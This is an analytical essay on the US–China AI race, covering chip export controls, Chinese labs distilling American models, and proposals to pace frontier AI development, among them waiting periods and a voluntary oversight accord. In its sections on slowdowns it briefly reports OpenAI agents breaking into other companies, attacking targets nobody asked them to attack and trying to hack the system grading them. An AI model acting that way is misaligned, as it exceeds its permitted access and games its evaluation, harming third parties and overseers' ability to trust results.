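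These results are very weak evidence of how governments will behave. They matter more if officials start asking AI for strategic advice, since the advice could depend on which company's model they use. In a *GT-HarmBench* scenario about autonomous weapons, Grok 4.1 Fast recommended speeding up, while Claude Opus 4.5 recommended a limit.

### States, firms and assumed payoffs

Every model described here treats each side as a single player with one set of aims. Roussel and colleagues admit this is unrealistic and point out that an American government also has to think about the next election. The president might prefer a joint pause while the leading labs prefer to race one another. The two countries could then be in a stag hunt while the companies inside one of them are in a prisoner's dilemma.

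In the models by Fudenberg and Koh and by Gan, a firm loses only its own future profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China. By their reasoning, pacing would be easier for a state that cared about its citizens' lives, because it would have more to lose. But states may also hate losing to each other more than companies do, and Armstrong and colleagues' model shows how much that can matter.

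The payoffs are guesses, and the two governments may guess differently. In the earlier example, racing alone is worthwhile only if the chance of losing control is below 20%. If the United States puts that chance at 30% and China puts it at 5%, the United States has the payoffs of a stag hunt and China has those of a prisoner's dilemma. China will then race whatever the United States does, and the best American response is to race too. If new evidence of danger convinced only the United States, both would still race unless the United States became willing to pause alone.

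## Slowing the rival with chip controls and limits on copying models

A government that expects its rival to race regardless can still try to slow it down. The United States mainly does this by keeping advanced chips, and the machines that make them, away from Chinese companies. American labs add a second obstacle when they stop Chinese developers from using American models' answers to train their own.

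### How a shortage of compute slows a developer

The time a training run takes is roughly the number of calculations divided by the product of the number of chips and the useful speed of each chip. A run that takes three months on 100,000 chips would take a year on 25,000. Few labs would wait that long for a model that would be out of date by the time it was finished, so a lab with fewer chips usually trains a smaller model or trains for less time.

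Losing compute also slows research, because developers try out ideas in many small runs before committing to a large one. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute makes research 1.9 times as fast. If the same relation holds when compute is cut, a lab that lost half its compute would do research about 30% more slowly, and one that lost three-quarters would go at about half speed.

Serving customers takes the same chips as developing new models. Justin Lin, who then led Alibaba's work on its Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing in January 2026 that meeting customers' demands took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a huge amount to its next generation of models. He put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the American leaders within three to five years at 20% or less.

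### Chips, machines and memory

American rules sort chips mainly by total processing performance, or TPP. This is a chip's top speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. The strictest controls begin at a TPP of 4,800. The table gives approximate figures for four Nvidia chips.

| Chip | TPP | Sales to China under American rules |
|---|---|---|
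| H800 | 15,800 | Legal until October 2023 |
| H20 | 2,400 | Legal until April 2025, stopped, then allowed again that summer |
| H200 | 15,800 | Effectively barred until January 2026, then judged case by case |
| B200 (Blackwell generation) | 36,000 | Barred |

Controls on chipmaking machines matter more in the long run than controls on chips, since one machine can help make chips for many years. The Dutch government has never let ASML ship China its most advanced machines, which print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light. Chinese factories get around this by using older machines to print the finest layers in several passes, which is slower and produces more faulty chips.

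High-bandwidth memory is another bottleneck. It consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the processor to supply it with data fast enough for it to work without delays. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, and the American company Micron make nearly all of it. The United States restricted its sale to China in December 2024. Even if Huawei had enough processors, it couldn't turn them into competitive AI chips without this memory, which Chinese memory makers are still learning to produce.

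### From the first controls to the H200

The October 2022 rules covered chips that were both powerful and able to exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower connections but was otherwise about as powerful as its best chip. A year later, Washington extended the rules to cover the H800. Nvidia then designed the H20, which had much less processing power but very fast memory. This made it poor for training models but good for running them for customers, since memory speed often limits how quickly a finished model can produce text.

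The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025 and reversed itself in July, later asking for 15% of the revenue. By then Beijing was discouraging Chinese companies from buying the chip. In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) explains that the H200 chips had to pass through the United States so the government could collect a 25% tariff.

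From January 2026, officials judged export applications one by one. Sellers had to show that exports wouldn't leave American customers short, that the Chinese buyers screened their own users, and that an independent American laboratory had tested the chips. By May, officials had approved more than 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips out of 3.4 million requested, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026). That is more than Huawei planned to deliver of its latest chip in all of 2026. Citing The Information, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* that Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, which issues the licenses, pushed his staff to approve H200 sales, sometimes over the objections of other agencies.

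Most of the chips did not arrive, mainly because China's planning agency insisted on approving each purchase. By August, ByteDance (the owner of TikTok) and Tencent had received about 10,000 H200s each, while Nvidia reportedly held around 500,000 that it had built largely for Chinese customers, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

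Sales then picked up, reaching $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on October 25, according to a Reuters report carried in Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). If each chip sold for $25,000 to $30,000, which is a guess, that would be 80,000 to 96,000 chips, about a tenth of the number approved. But on November 17 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had stopped these shipments and had no current plans to resume them. She did not explain why. Jensen Huang, who had lobbied for the sales, had resigned as chief executive the week before, but he was back in charge by the end of the month.

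### Rented chips and the bills before Congress

Until November 2026, a Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could rent the same chip in Malaysia. A rule that took effect on November 19 is meant to stop this. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster's guide, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone who exports or transfers an advanced chip needs a license if they know it will go to a data center that supplies "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China.

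"Significant" means a combined TPP above 12 million, or about 760 H200s or 330 B200s. This is a low limit. DeepSeek said it trained V3, the base model for R1, on 2,048 H800s, whose combined TPP is 2.7 times the limit. Splitting the work between buildings doesn't necessarily avoid the limit, because the rule adds together data centers that share resources over a network.

The rule also requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies operating there. Data centers that already serve Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster thinks some of the government's claims about the legal status of these existing arrangements can be disputed.

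The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. It is odd for an agency to say this about its own rule, and the wording suggests the administration was divided over chips.

Congress wants to go further. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reported on December 9 that the House's final version of the annual defense bill contained three export control measures and that Congress was on track to pass them within days:

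- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act, as first proposed in 2025, would require exported chips to include a way of checking where they are.
- The Match Act is aimed at chipmaking equipment, including ASML's.

Washington still allows case-by-case sales to China of the H200, a chip one generation older than Blackwell (Faisal, 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). A year before Congress moved to ban Blackwell sales, Nvidia, with White House support, had persuaded it to drop a similar measure, the Gain AI Act. The company had less influence in December 2026 because lawmakers were investigating Huang's relationship with a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singapore company and Nvidia customer. US authorities allege that Megaspeed helped divert Nvidia technology to China, which Megaspeed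 denies.

### What the controls have done so far

Leaders of Chinese labs say the chip shortage is real. DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, never money. In late 2025, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that their V3.2 model had less world knowledge than the best closed models because they had trained it with less compute. That admission is fairly good evidence, since a company gains little by telling customers what its model lacks.

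The most specific evidence concerns Moonshot, which rents its compute and prefers foreign providers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), based on unnamed sources, reports that Moonshot expects the time between major releases to grow from six months to twelve or more if it loses all its overseas compute. Given the relation between compute and research described above, losing about three-quarters of its compute would halve a lab's speed, so the forecast is plausible for a company that depends on foreign data centers.

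The American lead depends partly on how often Chinese labs release new models. Suppose Moonshot were China's only strong lab and each of its major models came out two months behind the frontier. If it released one every six months, its lag would grow from two months to eight before the next release, averaging five. With a release every twelve months, the lag would grow from two months to fourteen, averaging eight. Other Chinese labs and interim versions such as Kimi K3.1 Pro would keep the real lag shorter. But a model trained on fewer chips might start out more than two months behind.

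This forecast is for a complete cutoff, and the rule was only a week old when Reuters reported it. Moonshot could get licenses, find chips inside China, or write more efficient software. Data centers in Asia had started looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones, an early sign that Chinese customers were leaving. The price of renting an Nvidia B300, another Blackwell chip, fell from $7.72 an hour at the end of October to $7.19, although rental prices also move for other reasons.

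Smuggling weakens the controls by an unknown amount. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The top of that range is dozens of times the bottom, so the middle estimate is not very reliable. Huang no longer disputes that smuggling happens. "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it," he told a Senate committee on December 3, though he maintained that Nvidia had followed the law (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had by then put restrictions on seven Asian firms.

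Critics of the controls can fairly point out that after four years of restrictions, the best Chinese models are still only months behind the best American ones, and the measured lag has not clearly grown. If the policy was meant to stop China from building frontier models, it has failed.

Nobody knows how close China would be if its labs had been able to buy all the chips they could afford. The controls of those years also had large gaps. DeepSeek trained its most famous models on H800s, which the first version of the rules didn't cover, and other labs used stockpiled or rented chips. The record is therefore good evidence that loose controls don't hold China far back, but weak evidence about the effect of tight ones. The November rule will be a better test, but its results won't appear in public models until well into 2027.

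### Copying and the speed of the follower

In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese labs of distilling its Claude models. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 16 million exchanges with Claude, including more than 13 million by MiniMax, over 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, and its terms forbid customers from using Claude's answers to train competing models. It said it had traced the accounts through payment details, internet addresses and patterns in the requests, but outsiders can't check this evidence.

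DeepSeek's published details about R1 help put these numbers in context. When it released R1 in January 2025, DeepSeek also used about 800,000 worked examples, most written by R1, to train several smaller models, which became much better at mathematics and programming. MiniMax and Moonshot each had several times that many exchanges with Claude, enough to make a real difference to their models if most were useful. DeepSeek's exchanges with Claude numbered less than a fifth of the 800,000 examples, so the alleged copying explains much less of its progress.

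Chinese companies and their defenders have answered accusations of copying in several ways. In 2025, DeepSeek's researchers responded to an earlier accusation from OpenAI by telling the journal *Nature* that R1 had not learned by copying OpenAI's examples of reasoning, though they accepted that the web pages used to train the underlying model probably contained some text by other companies' AI. Moonshot attributes its recent progress to its own changes in model design. Others reply that American labs trained on books and websites without asking their authors, and so are badly placed to complain when someone learns from their models. The charge of hypocrisy is fair, but it doesn't affect whether the copying narrowed the gap.

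A follower can copy an ability only after the leader has built it, so copying ties the follower's speed to the leader's. Anthropic said that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. This is the most direct form of pass-through, in which an American advance also helps a Chinese lab, and it limits what the United States can gain from speeding up. A lab that mainly copies will also find it hard to get ahead of the model it is copying.

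American labs can limit the copying of their models without any new law by closing suspicious accounts, checking customers' identities and hiding the models' reasoning steps, which are especially useful for training. These defenses seem to be having some effect. Z.ai planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with roughly three trillion parameters, in November 2026. A source quoted in a Reuters report in The Business Times attributes the model's delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. The new limits on rented chips could push the release into 2027.

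In the same week as that report, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a 750-billion-parameter model that the company says performs as well as models three or four times its size. If that is true, Z.ai has made up for part of the shortage with better design. A lab that can no longer copy also has a stronger reason to learn to do the original work, so the defenses may slow Chinese labs now and make them more independent later.

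### The case for selling American chips

Huang makes a similar argument about hardware. He told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that giving up the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country". He thinks Chinese developers who can't buy Nvidia's chips will buy Huawei's and write their software for those chips, and that Huawei will use the income to improve its chips and sell them abroad. Eventually much of the world could run on Chinese technology, and the United States would have lost both the sales and the influence that comes with being China's supplier.

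The market has moved in the direction he predicted. Nvidia once dominated China's market for AI chips, but in 2026 Huang told investors that its share had dropped to zero. In *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, James (2026) concluded in August that the H200 had come too late because Chinese chips had already taken over the home market.

Supporters of controls reply that China was building its own chip industry anyway. Beijing set up a national investment fund for chips in 2014 and made self-sufficiency a formal goal the following year, long before the first AI chip controls. Its response to the H200 is better evidence. If American sales kept China dependent, Chinese officials had good reason to limit them, and they did so by making buyers apply for permission. They also wanted most of the chips kept in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run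 them. Feng (2026), in *Game-changer?*, quotes the view that Beijing let some in to "temporarily ease the training bottleneck" while it continued to pursue self-sufficiency. On that reading, the chips would have helped Chinese labs catch up without making China more dependent on Nvidia.

This reply only partly answers Huang's argument. Before 2022, China's big internet companies mostly ignored their government's wishes and bought Nvidia's chips because those chips were better. The controls gave these companies a reason to put money and engineers into Chinese chips, which state subsidies alone had not done.

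However, extra demand helps Huawei only if it can make more chips. Its main difficulty is supply, because Chinese factories lack the best machines and enough high-bandwidth memory. While that remains true, Chinese companies will buy every good chip Huawei produces, whether or not Nvidia is also selling, and Huawei will have few left to export. Huang's prediction becomes much more likely if the controls on machines and memory fail, which is a reason to enforce those controls more strictly than the ones on finished chips.

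His argument may be strongest in Southeast Asia. A data center owner in Malaysia or Thailand now needs American permission to buy chips that an American company in the same town can get without a license. Some of these owners may prefer a slightly worse supplier to one whose government can cut them off.

The case for chip controls also depends on how soon AI becomes decisive. Controls probably leave China short of compute for several years, but then with a stronger chip industry than it would otherwise have had. Someone who expects AI to transform national power before 2030 should accept that tradeoff, while someone who agrees with Ding that the effects will take decades has much less reason to.

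### Hostility and bargaining power

Denial could also make China less willing to cooperate on safety. When Congress first moved to put the three chip measures into the defense bill in July 2026, Beijing denounced them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*). A Chinese official who sees Washington trying to hold back China's whole economy will find it hard to believe that an American proposal to slow AI is about safety. China can also retaliate, as it did with its ban on mineral exports.

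So far the damage to diplomacy looks limited. Washington released the rule on rented chips as Trump was leaving for Asia, but he and Xi still met that month and, by China's account, promised more cooperation on AI. Such promises are easy to make, though, and nobody can tell from the meeting what China would have offered without the rule.

The usual reply is that controls give the United States something to trade. A China with all the chips it wanted would have less reason to accept limits on AI, which is why Salib wants to use the threat of throttling as leverage. The H200 decision is a discouraging precedent because the United States used some of its leverage for other things. Trump announced the decision after a summit with Xi, and Reuters describes the licenses as part of an arrangement the two governments negotiated. But the published conditions dealt with customers, supply and testing,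 and none required safer AI.

This kind of leverage also shrinks as China's factories improve, so an American government that wants to trade it for a safety agreement can't wait indefinitely. For at least 18 months, the AI Overwatch Act would give the president less freedom to offer Blackwell chips in exchange, though a ban written into law is a more believable threat than a policy that a president has already reversed twice.

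## Slowing one's own side while the rival continues

Chip controls reduce Nvidia's sales but don't slow American AI labs. Anyone who thinks AI is advancing too fast to be safe also has to consider slowing those labs, possibly without knowing what China will do. "Slowdown" can mean several policies, and some would delay the labs far more than others.

### Four kinds of slowdown

| Policy | What stops | What continues | Example |
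|---|---|---|---|
| Halt | Training of more capable models | Selling and studying existing models | The pause that the 2023 open letter asked for |
| Delay before release | Sale of a finished model | Use of the model inside the lab, and work on the next one | Anthropic's limited release of Claude Mythos Preview |
| Limit on the rate of progress | Part of the work on the next model | The rest of that work | A waiting period before a new model may help build its successor |
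| Safety rules | Nothing | Everything, at some extra cost | Required tests and audits |

Delaying a model's release protects the public from criminals who would misuse it. The delay does much less to prevent loss of control, because the company is already using the model internally. Amodei uses "pacing" to mean mainly a limit on the rate of progress, though his proposals also include safety rules.

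Washington has already slowed its own side slightly. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic suspended its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. Officials also made OpenAI postpone the general release of GPT-5.6 and limit who could use which version, Nolan reported. OpenAI's agents broke into other companies that July, and Altman said the incident had forced the company to pause its model training, according to Axios.

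### The objection that China will get there first

In steps, the usual argument against slowing down is:

1. If American labs slow down, Chinese labs will continue at about the same speed.
2. The slowdown will cost more time than the United States has in its lead.
3. China will therefore get the most powerful AI first.
4. That would be worse than the danger the slowdown was meant to reduce.
5. So American labs should not slow down.

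A long halt will use up any lead if the rival keeps going, which is a strong argument against one. Even Bauschard, who thinks Amodei exaggerates the danger of a Chinese lead, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues.

The argument is much weaker against a delay before release. The second premise usually fails in that case, because the lab loses sales but its researchers keep working. It also fails for safety rules that delay work by a few days. For a limit on the rate of progress, whether the premise holds depends on how strict the limit is and how long it lasts.

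Some people who don't care which country leads still object that slowing American labs only moves the danger to China, since an AI that escaped from a Chinese lab could harm Americans too. But if Chinese labs are several months behind, slowing American labs delays the dangerous AI and gives people those months to prepare. A slowdown by one country can't remove the danger, which is a good reason to want China to slow down too, but not a reason for the United States to hurry.

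### The price of ordinary safety rules

In November 2025 the blogger Scott Alexander tried to put a number on the second premise, in Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China*. He looked at the main American safety bills of the time, including California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. These mostly required large developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and report the results. His estimate went like this:

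1. Two nonprofits that test models, METR and Apollo Research, each spend roughly $5 million to $15 million a year. A large company might spend $25 million on similar work.
2. Training GPT-6 would probably cost $25 billion to $75 billion, so testing would add at most about a thousandth.
3. People at AI labs told him that staff time, complexity and delay would make the real cost about ten times higher, or 1%.
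4. The next round of demands, which he expected to be outside audits and location checks on chips, might add another 1%.
5. The United States had about ten times as much compute as China. If rules made training 2% more expensive, an American lab that could have trained a model 10 times the size of China's best could still train one about 9.8 times the size.

Alexander took a tenfold advantage in compute to be worth a lead of one to two years. If each doubling is worth the same amount of time, a 2% cost shortens that lead by only about three to six days.

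The tenfold figure is a little high, since Bogaart and colleagues' shares imply a ratio of about seven to one, but this hardly matters because the ratio would only fall from 7 to about 6.9. His conversion into time is less reliable. He assumed that better chips would keep American models one to two years ahead, but estimates for 2026 put the lead at two to eight months. Chinese labs have evidently made up for much of their chip shortage in other ways. Even if the whole lead is three months, though, the same proportional loss would be less than a day.

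The third step is the weakest, because it rests on a few unnamed people's impressions and measures delay in money. A lab can run most tests while it does other work, but if a rule made it wait two weeks for approval before using each new model internally, it would lose little money and about 15% of a three-month lead. Alexander considers that he may be wrong by a factor of ten and that there may be ten such rules. Ten rules that each add 10% would reduce a tenfold advantage to less than fourfold and use up about 40% of the lead.

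So his conclusion is convincing for the bills he examined. It can't be used to defend pacing, which is meant to cost time.

Alexander also compares safety rules with chip sales. He cites a projection by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, that without smuggling the United States would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026. With the usual rate of smuggling, it would add 10 times as much, and if Washington allowed the chip sales then under discussion, only about twice as much. On these figures, selling chips would shrink the American lead far more than any safety bill would. Washington later approved large sales of the H200, although most of the chips never arrived. An official can't consistently cite competition with China as the reason both for rejecting safety rules and for supporting those sales.

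He adds that safety rules might even lengthen the lead. SB 53 makes developers disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft, and a model that China can't steal is worth much more to the United States than 2% of its compute. A rule that prevented a minor disaster could also spare the industry a much harsher law passed in a panic. Both effects are plausible, but nobody has measured them.

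### Whether a follower slows down too

The first premise, that Chinese labs would continue at about the same speed, looks doubtful if they depend heavily on American work. The newsletter essay *America First* argues that if the researcher Gavin Leech's rough estimate of what lay behind Moonshot's progress is close to right, slowing American labs would probably also slow open models from the rest of the world. American labs could also preserve their lead by publishing new abilities more slowly while slowing their internal progress less. The essay calls all this speculation.

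There is some evidence that a rival progresses more slowly when it has less access to the leader's models for distillation. MiniMax couldn't have switched to the new Claude model within a day if Anthropic had held that model back, and better defenses against distillation reportedly helped delay Z.ai's GLM-5.5.

Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro improved after American labs had strengthened their defenses against copying, so Moonshot can make progress even when copying is hard. Chinese labs are also using AI to do AI research, and they compete with one another for customers. Google's caution with LaMDA is a discouraging example from inside the United States, since OpenAI didn't slow down to match.

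A pause in American releases would also take time to slow Chinese labs. A Chinese lab's next model is already in training, using answers the lab has collected from American models. A pause starting today would mostly affect the models after that one. Moonshot has been putting out a major release about every six months, so a three-month American lead could be gone before Chinese labs slowed noticeably.

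Halting training and delaying release also affect the rival differently. If American labs withhold a model but keep improving it, Chinese labs have less to copy and the real gap grows. Chinese labs can still learn from everything already on the market if American labs stop training. Pass-through is therefore probably highest for delayed release, which does the least to prevent loss of control.

### From the 2023 letter to the July letter

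In its March 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute asked AI labs for a six-month pause that would be public and verifiable and would cover all the important developers. It asked governments to impose a moratorium if the labs wouldn't agree quickly. Labs and outside experts were supposed to use the six months to write shared safety rules. The signatories included Elon Musk and Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI. Eric Schmidt replied that a six-month pause would simply benefit China. No major lab paused, and Musk started an AI company, xAI, that year.

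"Pacing the Frontier", the employees' letter of July 2026, asked only for the means to slow AI down later if necessary. According to thezvi, a little under half the signatures came from Anthropic. By one count, 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed, compared with 3.3% at OpenAI and 1.9% at Google. Musk's lab was notably absent from the signatories.

Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the letter, though OpenAI did so conditionally, saying only that the world might need to pace AI "at some point in the future". Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned about superintelligence for many years, welcomed the letter but thought it understated the danger. He would have written that society may need the option to stop before automated AI research accelerates out of control. thezvi agreed with him on the substance but thought far fewer people would have signed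 a letter that used the word "stop".

Pressure on the labs grew in early September. The lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws called on frontier labs to agree immediately on a joint framework for pacing (New York State Assembly, 2026). A few days later, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and published a warning that spread widely online.

### Amodei's September essay and the White House accord

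Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on September 12. The first of its three steps was to give outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access employees have. They would check that a lab was keeping its safety promises, report incidents, and examine both the finished models and how the lab trained them. Amodei compared them to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for anyone else.

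The second step was to set common standards and speed limits for companies in democratic countries. This would need government help, presumably because competitors who agree to hold back a product can break antitrust law. The third step was to coordinate with China and other authoritarian states.

Amodei claimed that coordinated pacing would give labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead in AI". It is easy to accept that labs would keep their commercial advantage if every American lab slowed down equally. But the United States would keep its whole lead only if China slowed down too, whether by agreement, for lack of chips or because it had less to copy.

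*Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* (Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar, 2026) reports that Altman, Musk and Hassabis all said over the same weekend that they supported a coordinated slowdown. Trump did not support one. He told reporters in Ireland that "negative forces" were "bringing up things that won't happen", and that he wanted to keep America's lead over China. He also thought winning would help address the risks, according to *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (Superville and Tang, 2026), but he didn't explain how.

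On September 29, Trump and six companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Mascellino describes four layers of control:

- Monitoring of each model's abilities and behavior during training and use.
- A separate internal team that checks whether the monitoring works.
- An outside auditor or evaluator.
- An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives everyone's reports and makes sure that the company fixes problems.

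The companies also promised to stop their models from getting into other people's systems, and to meet regularly to set standards. The accord doesn't limit the speed of development. It resembles the safety rules that take a little time to follow, except that it creates no legal duty. Trump called it "morally binding". The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that he was considering a ten-person board to police the safety of AI.

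Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks, by then an adviser to Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Two weeks earlier, Garekar (2026) had judged in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* that Congress was unlikely to pass major safety legislation before a serious incident.

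### The waiting period

On November 30, Amodei set out principles for a law. He wanted risk assessments, tests and embedded evaluators, and he wanted the government to be able to block a model's release, or a lab's internal training and use of it, if the risk to the public was unacceptable. A waiting period would limit speed most directly. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a model with significantly greater capabilities, a lab could not use it to improve future models. A government agency could extend the wait.

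Research continues during the wait because the lab still has its staff and its previous model. The lab loses only the extra help the new model would have given. A waiting period therefore sets the lab back much less than a halt of the same length, but it is also less effective.

Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. According to Parekh, it also delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The AI Futures Project modeled all three measures. Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026) gives the project's median estimates of how long each would delay two milestones.

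| Measure | Delay to AI that can fully automate AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60-to-90-day wait | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| Six-week delay in pretraining, with research continuing | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities in general | (same estimate) |

In the model, the longer wait starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement, which are generous assumptions. Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain, and he thinks the last row is slightly too low, but their order is still informative. A six-week delay achieves much less than a 14-day wait because it happens only once and the researchers keep working. Two months is also ten to twenty times the slowdown that Alexander's figures imply for the 2025 bills.

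### Why Amodei opposed a pause in 2023

Amodei's explanation is that researchers had too little to study in 2023, the same point he makes in his comparison with bacteria. Models then couldn't act coherently on their own or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks. He calls the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and how it can go wrong.

He also saw more danger. AI was speeding up its own development, and the behavior of OpenAI's agents alarmed him more than the damage they did. They had attacked targets nobody asked them to attack, sacrificed themselves for the group, and tried to hack the system grading them.

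This is a good reason for safety researchers to prefer a slowdown in 2026 to one in 2023. It is less convincing for others who have to prepare. In 2023, legislators could have written laws and engineers could have worked on ways to verify a slowdown without a more dangerous model to study. According to the July letter, the tools for pacing still did not exist. Waiting may also have made restraint harder, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where firms that start restraining themselves too late race forever.

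He still opposes a halt, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable" in the November essay. With pacing, he tries to get most of the extra safety without accepting the conclusion of the China objection.

### Critics of pacing

Leavy thinks even that would help China. In his view, a country can win either by reaching superintelligence first or by making the open-weight model that everyone else builds on, and Amodei's plan would hurt America's chances of both. China already leads in open models, and people downloaded Alibaba's Qwen three billion times in six months. Amodei wants a model's owner to be able to withdraw it if something goes wrong, which is impossible once its weights are public.

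Leavy is right that such a rule would discourage American companies from releasing their best models openly, but they mostly don't do this anyway. The best American open-weight model in December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind the frontier, so a waiting period for models that advance the frontier wouldn't affect it. His objection about superintelligence is the standard one and depends on how much delay pacing causes.

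Axios reported in December that Sacks had called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape regulation to suit themselves, usually by making compliance too expensive for smaller competitors. Audits and embedded evaluators cost a small company proportionally more. But by Alexander's estimate, training a frontier model will soon cost tens of billions of dollars, so the law would cover few small companies. The waiting period would also most hold back whichever lab has the best model. In September, Sacks had praised the companies for voluntarily accepting outside audits and board oversight. He and Amodei disagree largely about whether the law should require such measures, and companies can easily drop a voluntary promise when a competitor pulls ahead.

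Dave Karpf distrusts Amodei for nearly the opposite reason. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous and wants regulation, but he doesn't think the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when its chief executive proposed a slowdown. If every lab slowed down by the same amount, Anthropic would keep its lead.

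That suspicion is reasonable, although Anthropic's interests don't explain Amodei's change of mind very well. In March 2023 OpenAI had the best model, and a ban on training anything stronger than GPT-4 would have given Anthropic six months to catch up. Amodei saw little sense in that pause, though it would have helped his company, and later proposed a wait that binds the leader most. His November plan also addresses part of Karpf's objection by giving the decision to a government agency. But until that plan becomes law, Anthropic sets its own pace. Investors didn't seem worried about the cost, since Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading after the announcement.

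The mathematician Olle Häggström thinks that pace is absurdly fast. He had compared Amodei's September plan to driving in thick fog near the Grand Canyon and slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 50, when the driver ought to stop. After the 14-day pledge, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026). Even if the most dangerous period lasts six generations of Claude, which he considers optimistic, six waits of 14 days add up to only 12 weeks. Lifland's estimates suggest the real delay would be even shorter.

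Amodei calls the 14 days a "first small step". A lab that waited 90 days alone might lose its place to OpenAI. The AI Futures Project accepts that the experiment is useful practice, but disagrees with Amodei mainly about how much time safety needs. Amodei hopes to gain a year or two, while Lifland and his colleagues think it will take many years to learn how to make superintelligent AI safe.

### What a three-month lead can pay for

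If pass-through is k, every month by which the leader delays itself also delays the rival by k months. The leader therefore loses 1 − k months of its lead, and the longest delay that a lead of L months can pay for is

L / (1 − k)

A halt uses this up quickly and a mild limit uses it up slowly, but the total delay is the same.

| Lead | No pass-through | Half | Three-quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months |
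| 8 months | 8 months | 16 months | 32 months |
| 24 months | 24 months | 48 months | 96 months |

To get Amodei's extra year or two from a three-month lead, the United States would need a pass-through (the share of its own delay that also delays China) of 75% to 88%, and its lead would be gone by the end. With the 24-month lead that Anthropic hopes for in 2028, it could slow down for two years with no pass-through. Someone who wants a long American slowdown without China's agreement therefore has a strong reason to support tight chip controls first.

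The 60-to-90-day wait is a closer case. Lifland estimates that it would delay fully automated AI research by two months, which would leave one month of a three-month lead if China didn't slow down. The wait would delay AI that can do most office work by 3.5 to 5 months, which is longer than the whole lead. If China slowed by half as much, the United States would still be two to five weeks ahead when that AI arrived. An eight-month lead could cover the delay in either case, so the size of the American lead, which is uncertain, matters as much here as the design of the law. American labs also have more chips, which may let them lengthen their lead as AI takes over research, although a waiting period would reduce that advantage.

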